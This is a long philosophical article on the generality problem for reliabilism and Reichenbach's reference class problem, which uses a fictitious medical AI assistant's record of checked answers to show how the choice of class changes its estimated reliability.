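# The generality problem and the choice of a reference class for a source's reliability

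## What a source's reliability is and why it depends on a class

A source's reliability is the share of its claims in a stated class of cases that are true. A source is whatever produces the claim: a witness, a thermometer, an AI system. Reliability matters most to people who cannot check a claim for themselves. A patient with no medical training cannot judge a diagnosis, but he can ask how often the doctor has been right, and a good record gives him some reason to believe her. That rate depends on which cases are counted. The doctor has one rate over all her patients, another over patients with chest pain, and perhaps a third over patients with chest pain seen at the end of a night shift. The new patient may belong to all of these groups.

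Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call this difficulty the generality problem, and philosophers of probability, following Hans Reichenbach, call it the reference class problem.

### From a record to a rate

Estimating a source's reliability requires a record of checked claims, which are past claims whose truth someone has established independently of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel about a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her record has a success rate of 100%, but it contains no checked claims because she has never looked in the tank.

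For a medical answer, a proper check might be a laboratory result or a specialist's review. But a check can miss errors or mark acceptable answers as wrong, so Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes an actual failure from the judgement that one occurred.

If a class contains *n* checked claims and *k* of them are true, the observed rate for that class is *k*/*n*. This rate is evidence of the source's reliability but can differ from it, because the class usually also includes many claims that nobody has checked and claims the source has not yet made. The smaller *n* is, the further the observed rate is likely to be from the true rate.

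Accounts of reliability also differ on which cases belong in the ratio. One reading counts only the claims that the source actually produces over the long run, while another counts the claims it would produce in realistic circumstances, including ones that never arise. Goldman (1979) left the matter open in *What Is Justified Belief?* because he thought everyday talk of justification is vague about it. *Beyond transparency*, a 2025 work on the epistemology of algorithms, takes the second reading. The two readings can give different results for a source that people seldom use. If an assistant has answered only three easy questions, all correctly, its actual frequency of truth is perfect, but its tendency to produce truths may still be poor.

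On either reading, a rate needs more than one case. A process token is the single event in which a source produced a particular claim. It happened once, and the claim was either true or false, so the token has no success rate of its own, just as a single coin toss can't come up heads 50% of the time. A process type is a repeatable kind to which a token belongs, such as answering a medical question or reading a dial in poor light. Goldman observed that only types have statistical properties "such as producing truth 80% of the time". Every token belongs to many types, because many descriptions are true of it.

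A reference class is the set of cases whose observed rate someone applies to the case at hand. For each process type, the set of all its tokens is a candidate. A coarse class has few defining features and many members, and adding features makes it finer and smaller. Direct inference is the step from the rate in a class to a probability for one of its members. For example, if 80% of the assistant's answers about drugs were right, and this is one of its answers about drugs, then the probability that this one is right is 80%. Insurers have set premiums this way for centuries. The form of the inference doesn't determine which class to use, so someone could choose a different class containing the same answer and reach a different conclusion by an equally well-formed inference.

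Process reliabilism is the theory of knowledge that depends most directly on such rates. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to give reasons for the belief. Goldman gave the theory its standard form, and Conee and Feldman (1998) used the choice of process type to argue against it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share of true beliefs must be well above one half, but the exact threshold is as vague as the concept of justification itself.

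Reliabilism concerns beliefs, and an AI system's output is not a belief until someone believes it. If a user believes whatever the system outputs, her chance of forming a true belief equals the system's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations", in the words of *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023). Deciding which situations are relevant is the problem of choosing a reference class.

Engineers often mean something else by reliability, and the difference can mislead. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and treat all four as separate from accuracy. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the system succeeds, and average the results over tasks. The value is 1 when *p* is either 1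 or 0. An assistant that gets a dosage question wrong on every run is therefore perfectly consistent on that question, although none of its answers are true.

Software engineers also use "reliability" in a sense closer to the philosophers' one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, on Zhao's account, as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without a failure. If its errors are independent, a source that is right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of getting ten answers right in a row (0.9 to the tenth power). The generality problem concerns the 90% figure.

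### One claim in four classes

In a fictitious example, a medical AI assistant has a record of 1,000 checked answers, 900 of them correct. Of the 1,000 answers, 200 were about pharmacology, and 160 of those were correct. The pharmacology answers included 20 about rare drug interactions, and 11 of those were correct. Two of those 20 answers were about a drug that regulators approved this year, and both were correct.

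The assistant now makes a claim about a rare interaction involving that new drug, and nobody has checked it. The user's rule is to act on an answer without checking it only if the probability that it is right is at least 85%.

| Reference class | Checked answers | Correct | Observed rate | Verdict at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medical answers | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | Trust |
| Pharmacology | 200 | 160 | 80% | Distrust |
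| Rare drug interactions | 20 | 11 | 55% | Distrust |
| Rare interactions of the new drug | 2 | 2 | 100% | Trust |

The claim belongs to all four classes. The user should trust it if she uses the broadest class, distrust it if she uses either of the next two, and trust it if she uses the narrowest, although the claim and the record are the same in each case. "Distrust" here means only that she should check the claim before acting, since an answer with an 80% chance of being right is still probably right.

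A threshold of 85% need not be arbitrary. Suppose that checking an answer takes 15 units of her time or money and always reveals an error, while acting on a wrong answer loses her 100 units. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it unchecked has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *p*), which is 15 or less once *p* reaches 0.85. With the rate for all medical answers, the expected loss is 10, so checking is a waste. With the rate for rare interactions, it is 45, so checking is worthwhile. The choice of class therefore matters in practice, even to someone with no interest in theories of justification.

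None of the four rates is a miscalculation, and they do not contradict one another as descriptions of the record. A coarse rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts. Outside pharmacology the assistant gave 800 checked answers and got 740 right, which is 92.5%. Pharmacology supplies one fifth of the record, and

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 92.5% = 90%.

The pharmacology figure also averages over different kinds of question. Of the 180 pharmacology answers that did not concern rare interactions, 149 were correct, about 83%, and the 20 on rare interactions lower the average to 80%. The overall figure of 90% therefore depends a good deal on questions quite unlike the new one. A company selling the assistant could accurately quote that 90%, while a critic could accurately quote the 55% for rare interactions.

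Narrowing the class need not move the rate steadily towards the truth about the case. In the example, the rate falls from 90% to 55% and then jumps to 100% on the strength of two answers. In other cases the rate rises at each step. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* describes someone who believes that she is looking at a computer. Her belief can be classed under visual perception, visual perception under favourable conditions, or visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time. Reliability rises with each narrower type, and the belief goes from moderately to highly to impeccably justified, provided that the last type has just one instance and that instance is true. With a class of one, the rate is 100% if the claim is true and 0% if it is false, so a user who knew the rate would already know whether the claim was true and would not need a record.

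The class of all medical answers, at one end of the table, has plenty of evidence but leaves out features of the new claim that seem to matter, above all that it concerns a rare interaction, a subject on which the assistant has done badly. The class for the new drug, at the other end, includes those features but has almost no evidence. The two classes in between are compromises. They happen to lead to the same verdict here, but they would lead to different verdicts if the threshold were 75%.

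The example is also simpler than real cases because its classes are nested. A real claim also belongs to classes that only partly overlap with these, such as answers about elderly patients or answers to questions typed in Portuguese. Some answers about elderly patients are also answers about pharmacology, but neither class contains the other, so the rule "take the narrower one" doesn't select either.

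### Three questions

Disputes about the right class often run together questions that have different answers.

It is an open question whether the new claim has a single true probability of being correct, given by one of the four classes or some fifth one. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, calls this the metaphysical reference class problem and thinks it dissolves. On his view, every probability is the probability of one thing given another. The claim then has a probability of 90% given that it is a medical answer and 80% given that it is a pharmacology answer, and these figures are compatible, just as a town can be ten miles from one city and forty from another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which treats probabilities as things that people construct with models, goes further and argues that the reference class problem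 is not a real problem. Process reliabilists have less room to accept this kind of answer, because their theory is supposed to determine whether a given belief is justified, and according to Conee and Feldman it cannot do so until someone specifies the type whose reliability counts.

The epistemological problem is which class a person with limited evidence should use. Telling a user that reliability depends on the class does not help her decide whether to act on an answer or check it. Hájek concedes that his treatment of the metaphysical problem does not solve this one. Discovering the right class would not solve it either. If the right class turned out to be the one for the new drug, the user would still have only two checked answers in it, and she might do better with a rate from a coarser class that she knows to be slightly wrong. Conversely, even if no class were the right one, there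 could be a sensible rule for choosing classes that leads to few serious mistakes over many decisions.

It is easier to collect enough cases in a fine class when the source is an AI system. A hospital could put several hundred new questions about rare interactions to the assistant, whereas a human specialist might see three such cases a year. Somebody still has to establish the right answers.

AI developers usually report accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs on a fixed set of test questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* points out that such a set may not represent the questions a system gets in use. In that paper's evaluation, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Zhao reports that changing the assumed mix of the two kinds of task substantially changed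 the model's inferred reliability, though the mixes were illustrative and had not been measured in real use. On a plain weighted average, the model would pass the 85% threshold only if more than about 83% of a user's questions were of the kind it handled better. Two people who ask the same system different mixes of questions can therefore face different error rates.

It is also less clear what counts as the same source. Zhao counts the model's weights, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves and the filters on its output as parts of the configuration being assessed, and a change to any of them can make earlier evidence less relevant. If the company behind the medical assistant updated it last week, the 1,000 checked answers came from the earlier version. The user then has to decide whether those answers belong in the record of the system that made the new claim. This is another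 choice of class, and she has to make it before she reaches any of the four in the table.

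## The generality problem for process reliabilism

Process reliabilism cannot determine whether any belief is justified until someone specifies the relevant process type. This difficulty stems from what Goldman wanted the theory to do.

### Goldman's theory and its need for types

Goldman wanted to explain in non-epistemic terms why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. Epistemic terms, such as "justified", "knows" and "has good grounds", already imply a judgement about someone's grounds. He allowed himself terms such as "believes", "is true", "causes" and "is deducible from". His model was act-utilitarianism, which defines right actions by the happiness they produce, without using moral words.

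Goldman first tried some older principles. According to one, a belief is justified if the believer cannot doubt it. But during the Watergate affair, a devoted supporter of President Nixon might have been unable to doubt Nixon's honesty even after the most damaging evidence came out, and the supporter's belief would still not have been justified. According to another, a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Belief in any mathematical truth meets this condition trivially, because the truth holds whatever anyone believes, so a person who arrived at a difficult theorem through muddled reasoning would be justified in believing it. Goldman concluded that these principles fail because they ignore why the person holds the belief, and that a correct principle has to concern the belief's causes.

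He then compared good causes of belief with bad ones. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. Reliability seemed to separate the two groups. Inference needed an extra clause, since even perfect reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. An inferential process therefore has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its starting beliefs are true. Those starting beliefs must also be justified.

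Reliability belongs to process types, since a single token has no rate of truth. Goldman saw that reliability would vary with how broadly one drew the types. He thought that ordinary people draw them broadly, but admitted that he could not state the rule they follow. He tentatively suggested that the relevant types should be neutral about content, which would exclude processes such as inferring whatever the Pope asserts.

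### Types that are too narrow or too broad

Richard Feldman developed the generality problem in *Reliability and Justification* (1985). In his example, his belief that it was sunny came from a process that was perceptual and visual, took place on a Wednesday and led to a true belief. The process therefore belongs to several types, which differ in reliability. Feldman called the type whose reliability determines whether the belief is justified the "relevant" type, and described two ways an account of relevance can go wrong.

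If the account makes types very narrow, some will have only one instance, and their reliability will be either 100% or 0%. A lucky guess would then count as justified and a reasonable mistake as unjustified, which Feldman called the Single Case Problem. The No-Distinction Problem arises if the account makes types very broad, because beliefs of plainly different standing then fall under the same type and come out equally justified. If "inferring" is a type, for example, an actuary's forecast is no better justified than a gambler's conclusion that red is due. The medical assistant's overall 90% has the same fault, because it covers both easy questions and rare interactions.

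In *How to Think about Reliability*, Alston (1995) thought he could solve the Single Case Problem by counting the beliefs a process would produce as well as those it does. A process type with one actual instance has many possible ones, and its reliability is the share of true beliefs across a suitable range of them. This solves the problem for types that happen to be rare, but not for types whose description already settles whether the belief is true. "Process that leads to a true belief" would be perfectly reliable over any range of cases, actual or possible.

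Feldman also suspected that the freedom to choose a process type explained some of reliabilism's appeal. A philosopher can decide by intuition whether a belief is justified and then describe the process so that the theory agrees. A critic can also cheat, by choosing a description that makes the theory conflict with intuition.

### Conee and Feldman's conditions

Conee and Feldman begin with an obviously justified belief. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows trees well, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that produced her belief belongs to the type of visually initiated belief formation, which is fairly reliable, and to the type of judging a tree to be a maple from a maple-like appearance, which is much more reliable. Because a window pane is solid, the process also belongs to the type of identifying the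 species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions on any rule for finding the relevant type. It must be principled, so nobody may pick types case by case to fit the verdicts they already want. They compare doing so to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and, after each race, naming some feature of the winner as what made it suitable. The rule must also give defensible verdicts, since it is easy to write a rule that assigns every token some type. Finally, it must remain true to the spirit of reliabilism. A theorist could recognise just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", and get good verdicts, but those verdicts would depend on the quality of the evidence rather than on reliability. Conee and Feldman allow the rule to be vague or sensitive to context wherever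 justification is.

### Common sense, science and context

Everyday language offers too many types for a single process. Smith's process was visual, it was a way of identifying trees, and it took place indoors and in the daytime. Everyday types also group together beliefs that are not equally justified. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. More detailed types have the same problem. Visual judgements about the species of a close, unobstructed object in bright sunlight include those of people who are drunk or who have never seen the species from that angle. Classifying processes by a person's habits of mind works no better. Smith may use several habits at once, such as recalling which trees grow locally and counting the points on a leaf, and she may use none when she simply notices a cardinal on a branch, though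 she is still justified.

In *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, Olsson (2011) treats a major part of this dispute as empirical, because it concerns how often people converge when they assess reliability. He finds the work in cognitive psychology more encouraging than Conee and Feldman suppose, though he thinks further experiments are needed to settle the matter. Convergence would answer the complaint that there are too many everyday types, but not, by itself, the complaint about the hasty glance, since people could all agree on a type that contains both good and bad beliefs.

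Alston looked to psychology for a process type that does not depend on anyone's choice of words. On his account, a belief-forming process is the operation of a function that takes certain features of an experience, or certain prior beliefs, as input and returns a belief. Smith might be responding to the shape of the leaves, the outline of the tree or the texture of the bark. Alston assumed that there is a fact about which of these Smith is responding to, and that the function actually at work determines the type. The day of the week is not an input, so it does not affect the type.

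In inference, the function is a principle of reasoning. Suppose Sam believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that John is well, and concludes that John will come. Sam may be following modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Or he may tend to reach that conclusion from any beliefs about John. Giving Sam other premises would help to show which. Alston admitted that reliabilists "may as well pack their bags and go home" if there are no such facts about the mind, since his answer depends on them.

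Conee and Feldman grant that Smith responded to the leaves. They object that many functions map the leaf shape she saw to her belief that a maple is nearby. A narrow one covers only that exact shape. A wider one maps a range of similar shapes to the same belief. An even wider one maps leaf shapes in general to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Smith has all these dispositions and exercises them all in a single act of recognition. Similarly, when a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and physics gives no reason to call just one of these real.

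Alston argued that the content of the belief narrows the choice of function, since a function that returns only "there is a tree" did not produce the belief about a maple. But the wide function that sorts leaves into maples, oaks and elms also returns "maple" when its input is a maple leaf, so his argument doesn't exclude it. His tests could help identify the mechanism at work by showing that Smith uses leaves and ignores bark, but they would not settle how generally to describe that mechanism, because her responses would fit both the narrow and the wide description.

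Goldman suggested making the functions that produce beliefs maximally specific, so that any difference in input that the mind registers makes a different function. Conee and Feldman develop this into a rule that groups process tokens together only if they share every causally active feature from the experience to the belief. The rule gives each token exactly one type, but all the beliefs in a type have the same content. Any type that ends in a mathematical truth is therefore perfectly reliable, so a person who reaches a theorem through muddled reasoning counts as justified. Goldman had made justification depend on a belief's causes to avoid this result.

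The rule also fails for ordinary beliefs. Suppose that only elm leaves have a certain pattern of tiny notches. Smith recognises the pattern because she knows elms. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only an elm would start either process, so each process's type is perfectly reliable, and under the theory Jones's numerology is as good as Smith's knowledge of elms. This seems to me the most damaging objection to very specific types, because reliabilism was supposed to judge beliefs by how people get to them from experience.

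The relevant process type might instead be the one used in psychologists' best explanation of the belief. Ralph Baergen drew on David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system classifies objects roughly before it classifies them finely. From this he argued that "it is an animal" and "it is a mountain goat" come from different processes, and that the first is more reliable. Conee and Feldman reply that the more general belief is not always better justified. A person may know at a glance that she is seeing a whale but have weaker grounds for thinking it is a mammal. They also doubt that any one explanation is best for every purpose.

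Mark Heller proposes that the speaker's context selects the type. This works in some cases. Suppose a driver says that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. Conee and Feldman's main objection is that other cases lack such a context. When Jones remarks that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, nobody has listed any types, and Jones may have none in mind. Speakers can also have the wrong type in mind. Jones may dismiss Smith's identification of a bird because she only glimpsed it in poor light, when she actually recognised its song.

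### Whether the conditions are fair

Goldman's own aims support all three conditions. He wanted an explanation, which rules out choosing types case by case. He wanted to capture ordinary standards, so the verdicts have to be plausible. He also banned epistemic terms, which excludes a type such as "belief based on adequate evidence". A reliabilist who hoped to reform ordinary standards could tolerate some implausible verdicts, but that project would differ from Goldman's.

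Some philosophers still doubt that reliabilists need to give a general rule, and *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends this view. Frederick Schmitt had earlier offered five constraints on relevant types without a formula for combining them, and relied on people's intuitions about which processes matter. Conee and Feldman reply that if the weights can change from case to case, even a process's duration and its distance from the centre of the earth could be used to get acceptable verdicts. They concede, though, that people apply the phrase "good athlete" competently with no fixed weighting of speed, strength and endurance. The lack of a formula is therefore not a decisive objection by itself. The more serious problem is the one Feldman described in 1985, that reliabilists may reach a verdict first and choose the type afterwards. They would have a good answer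 to this if people could agree on the type before judging the belief.

The demand for a single type is also stronger than necessary. If every remaining candidate were well above the threshold for justification, the belief would be justified whichever one counted. The medical assistant's reliability rate for pharmacology is very different from its rate for rare drug interactions, but both are below 85%, so they lead to the same decision. This helps only after something has narrowed the candidates, and Smith's still include the unreliable type with the solid obstruction.

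Conee and Feldman go too far when they apply to inference their condition that a solution must remain true to the spirit of reliabilism. They argue that if reliabilists sorted inferences by logical pattern, their theory would become the familiar view that good inferences preserve truth, and "process" would be just a label. But Goldman counted "is deducible from" as a non-epistemic term, and conditional reliability still depends on how often conclusions are true when the premises are true. A reliabilist can therefore sort inferences by logical pattern without borrowing from a rival theory. The problem is harder for perception, where no list of logical patterns is available.

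### Which process produced the belief

*The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012) illustrates the familiar generality problem with someone who learns from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is president. Believing something because a newspaper printed it is reliable, but believing something because *The Onion* printed it is not. Forming the belief that Obama is president, by any method, was very reliable in 2012. In this example, it is clear what the process token is, and only its type is in doubt.

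Weatherson adds that it can also be unclear which token process to assess, because one belief may complete several overlapping processes of different lengths. He compares this to a journey from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. The traveller's last step completes a walk from the subway station, a trip by public transport from the airport and the whole journey from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way through Manhattan but often misses flights, the walk is a reliable process and the whole journey is not. We can't say whether he arrived by a reliable process until we fix a starting point, and even a perfect rule for assigning types to tokens would not determine where that is.

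Sometimes a better description of the last step removes the conflict. A man hears an astrologer predict that Napoleon will win the 2013 presidential election, believes it, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is valid, but the whole process is unreliable. Weatherson resolves the case by describing the last step as deduction from an unreliably formed belief. Goldman's clause for inference gives the same result, because the starting belief is unjustified.

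That clause does not help when a device, D, is highly reliable but its user has no evidence of this. She sees that D reads p, comes to believe both that it reads p and that p is true, and concludes that D was accurate. Roxanne reasons about her fuel gauge in the same way. Each step looks reliable and starts from justified beliefs, but the whole process amounts to checking whether a device is accurate by trusting its reading. Hilary Kornblith had argued that this longer process is unreliable. If he is right, Weatherson replies, the final belief results from both a reliable process and an unreliable one, so the theory makes it both justified and unjustified. Rejecting the last step would mean restricting ordinary deduction, and the restriction would have to cover more than conclusions about D, since it would also have to block the conclusion that either D was accurate or it will snow tomorrow.

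The contradiction depends partly on the choice of types. Since D is highly reliable, trusting D and concluding that D was accurate nearly always leads to a truth. The long process is unreliable only as a way of assessing devices in general, whereas the step from D's reading to p is reliable as a way of using D in particular. Because the example mixes a broad type with a narrow one, it does not cleanly separate the temporal problem from the old one. The journey example does separate them, because its stages can differ in reliability even when they are described consistently. Restricting the process to its final stage, as Alston does, would settle the starting point, but it would leave a reliabilist with no objection to what Roxanne does.

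### Whether every theory faces the problem

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, argues that reliabilism's rivals have no right to treat the problem as a reason for rejecting it. Any plausible theory, he says, must allow for reflective justification, in which a person is justified because she knows that she reached her belief by a highly reliable method. His main example is Sandra, a doctor who must judge whether Sam, a heart attack patient, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree that she knows to be more reliable than doctors' own judgement:

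1. If Sam's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was not above 91, he is at high risk.
2. If it was above 91 and he is not older than 62.5, he is at low risk.
3. If he is older than that, he is at high risk if he has sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) and at low risk if he does not.

The tree classifies Sam as low risk, and Sandra believes it. She seems justified, apparently because the tree is reliable. In a second example, someone believes that Lincoln was the sixteenth president because a person she knows to be reliable about American history told her so. A user who trusts the medical assistant because of its record reasons in the same way. But the process that produced Sandra's belief also belongs to countless other types, and Bishop asks why her justification should depend on the reliability of the tree rather than the reliability of those other types.

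His third example shows why the question needs an answer. Paula spends an afternoon balancing her chequebook and does a few thousand simple sums correctly. At 4:55 she starts forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future, and she defends them by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five are true. If she did 3,000 sums correctly and formed 20 false beliefs about her future, 99.3% of the beliefs of that type would be true. She is plainly unjustified, although she too cites a type she knows to be reliable.

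Bishop considers several replies on behalf of an internalist, a philosopher who thinks justification depends only on what is available to the believer's own mind. Two of them fail because Paula can give them too. One is that the relevant type is the one the believer decided to use, and the other is that she may infer that her belief is probably true because most beliefs of its type are. The internalist also cannot always appeal to direct evidence about the case. Because she relies on the tree, Sandra may not have looked for all the relevant facts about Sam, and the person who trusts the historian may know almost nothing about Lincoln.

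The internalist could instead appeal to a basic principle that beliefs formed with the tree are justified. Bishop objects that nobody has stated a principle that covers the tree but excludes Paula's afternoon, and that reliabilists could borrow one if somebody did. He imagines Andres, a doctor whose mind follows the same tree without his knowing it. Sandra decided to use the tree and knows it is reliable, but those facts cannot be what makes it the relevant type for her, because Paula has the equivalent of both. So whatever does make it the relevant type for Sandra should also make it the relevant type for Andres.

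Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that an evidentialist can explain the justification in these examples without facing a similar problem. Evidentialism is the theory that a person is justified in believing something if her total evidence supports it. It does not mention a relevant type, so it needs no rule for finding one. An evidentialist can say that Sandra knows the tree's record and has no sign that Sam is an exception, while Paula knows that her last five minutes were nothing like arithmetic. These facts are part of their evidence, so neither woman can pick one rate and ignore everything else she knows. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, also finds no parallel difficulty for evidentialism and still counts the generality problem as a reason to prefer it.

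Conee has the stronger argument that the theories are not incomplete in the same way, because only reliabilism makes justification depend on the rate of a type it has not specified. But Bishop is right that evidentialists still have to choose among rates. If Sandra learned that the tree did badly with patients of Sam's age, her total evidence would contain two rates, and she could not work out from "believe what the evidence supports" how much weight to give each. Evidentialists need an account of that support before she can apply their theory.

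### The state of opinion in 2026

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still treats the generality problem as one of the main challenges to reliabilism. His version of Smith's case lists seven descriptions of her process, from "perception" to forming a belief about a maple by sight while wearing clean Converse shoes. He is more hopeful than Conee and Feldman, who called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Experiments by Martin Jönsson suggest that people often agree on how to describe a belief-forming process, and Jack Lyons has used cognitive science to define types by the mind's information-processing algorithms. Beddor thinks the pessimism may be excessive because cognitive scientists already distinguish between processes, for instance between recognising faces and recognising other things by sight. But he reports that philosophers still dispute whether any proposal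 fully succeeds, and he is sympathetic to a reliabilism that includes parts of evidentialism.

The choice of types also affects how reliabilists can answer other objections. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a red sculpture in a gallery, and a staff member mistakenly tells her that it is a white one under red lights, but she still believes it is red. Most people would say that she is no longer justified, although her eyesight is good and the sculpture really is red. A reliabilist could reply that she is now using a less reliable process, vision while ignoring a warning. But if everyday descriptions determine the type, most people would probably still call the process vision, and the theory would wrongly count her as justified.

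## The reference class problem in probability

Philosophers of probability met the same difficulty more than a century before epistemologists did. The English logician John Venn took probability to be the frequency of a result in a long series of similar cases. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), he pointed out that a single case belongs to many such series. He wrote that every individual thing has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it" (quoted in Stern 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

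Venn illustrated the problem with invented statistics, in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures can be true, since most English people do not have consumption and most people with consumption are not English. John Smith is English and has consumption, so the first figure counts against sending him to Madeira as strongly as the second counts in favour. According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Venn seems to have thought that nobody could draw a conclusion from two such figures alone.

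### Reichenbach's rule

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of cases. A single event has no such limit. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (Fetzer, 1977) quotes him as calling talk of a single event's probability "an elliptical mode of speech". He thought people need to talk this way because they have to act on single cases. He called the number they assign to a single case its "weight", and that number has to come from a reference class.

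In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Reichenbach's rule for choosing the class was to take "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", as Fetzer quotes it. Hájek also has "reliable", but Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, quote the sentence with "suitable", probably by mistake, since "suitable" occurs a little earlier in the same passage. "Reliable" here means that the statistics are dependable, not that a source is often right.

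Reichenbach added two instructions. When two classes overlap, the forecaster should use the class of cases that belong to both, so she should estimate the life expectancy of a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis from data on 21-year-old men with tuberculosis. She may also ignore any feature that makes no difference to the rate. In modern notation, a feature *C* is irrelevant to a result *A* within a class *K* if P(*A* | *K* and *C*) = P(*A* | *K*). For example, a man's initials are irrelevant to his life expectancy. Wesley Salmon later based an account of the right class on this test.

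Reichenbach expected the rate to settle as the class narrowed, though not necessarily at 0% or 100%, because quantum mechanics suggests that some events remain uncertain under any description. He also accepted that the choice of class depends on what the forecaster knows. The death rate among 21-year-old men does not depend on whether anyone has measured it, but the rate an insurer should use for one of them changes when the insurer learns that he has tuberculosis.

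Fetzer doubts that narrowing the reference class has a sensible end, even for someone who knows everything. His example is a morning when his car, a 1970 Audi with a particular mileage, would not start. The weather was misty, and he had drunk a cup of coffee half an hour earlier. A full enough description of that attempt fits no other event in history. Moisture in the distributor may have mattered and the coffee presumably did not, but nobody can learn this from frequencies in a class with one member, because there is no second case to compare. The objection counts against Reichenbach's account of the ideal class. It has less force against his rule as practical advice, because the rule stops the narrowing when reliable statistics are no longer available.

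### How dependable the statistics must be

Reichenbach gave no test for when statistics are dependable, so the class his rule selects depends on how many checked answers the user requires. For the medical assistant's claim about the new drug, the rule selects the narrowest class, at 100%, if two checked answers are enough. If she requires at least 20, it selects rare drug interactions, at 55%, and if she requires at least 100, it selects pharmacology, at 80%. Reichenbach saw that statistics are often fragmentary and wrote of "balancing the importance of the prediction against the reliability available", but this describes the task without explaining how to do it. How many cases are needed to estimate a rate is a separate statistical question.

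Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher who built a formal system of direct inference, used intervals instead of single rates. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an example. Suppose someone knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. If he always used the more specific class, he would conclude that Tweety, a magpie, chirps with a probability between 0% and 99%, even though he has no evidence that magpies differ from other birds. Under Kyburg's strength rule, he can use the wider class's interval when it lies inside the more specific class's interval, as it does here. If neither interval contains the other, the two conflict, and he must use the more specific class.

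The rule gives a definite answer about the new drug. Suppose the user takes the standard 95% confidence interval for each class, a range that allows for the number of answers checked. The intervals run from about 88% to 92% for all medical answers, from 74% to 85% for pharmacology, from 32% to 77% for rare interactions and from 16% to 100% for the new drug. The last interval contains the one for rare interactions, so she has no sign that the new drug is different and can ignore its two correct answers. The interval for rare interactions conflicts with those for both wider classes, and it takes precedence because its class is more specific. The whole interval is below her threshold of 85%, so she checks the answer. She did have to choose the 95% confidence level, and to that extent the question of dependability is still open. But she can choose that level once, before she sees any answers,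 which leaves less room for picking the class that suits her.

Reichenbach's and Kyburg's rules also need some limit on what counts as a class. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. Eric also belongs to the class consisting of himself and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients and may have thousands of members, but its rate of hepatitis is close to zero. Anyone could do the same with the assistant's record by grouping the new answer with the 40 pharmacology answers that were wrong. Kyburg and John Pollock, another philosopher who worked on direct inference, therefore adopted restrictions that exclude classes formed by joining two descriptions with "or". Bacchus and colleagues object that doctors sometimes have data on such classes. For Tay-Sachs disease,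 for example, a doctor might know only one combined rate for babies of eastern European Jewish or of certain French-Canadian families. Kyburg also conceded that his restrictions did not exclude every artificial class.

### Two classes that overlap

Suppose the assistant gives another answer about pharmacology, and this one cites a source. The user has only a summary of the record, with a total for each class. Fifteen of the past answers belong to both classes, and nobody has gone back to check them individually.

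| Class | Answers | Right | Wrong | Rate | Verdict at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | Distrust |
| Cites a source | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% | Trust |
| Both | 15 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Neither of the first two classes contains the other, so she can't take the narrower one. Reichenbach would have her use the 15 answers in both classes, but she doesn't know whether those were correct.

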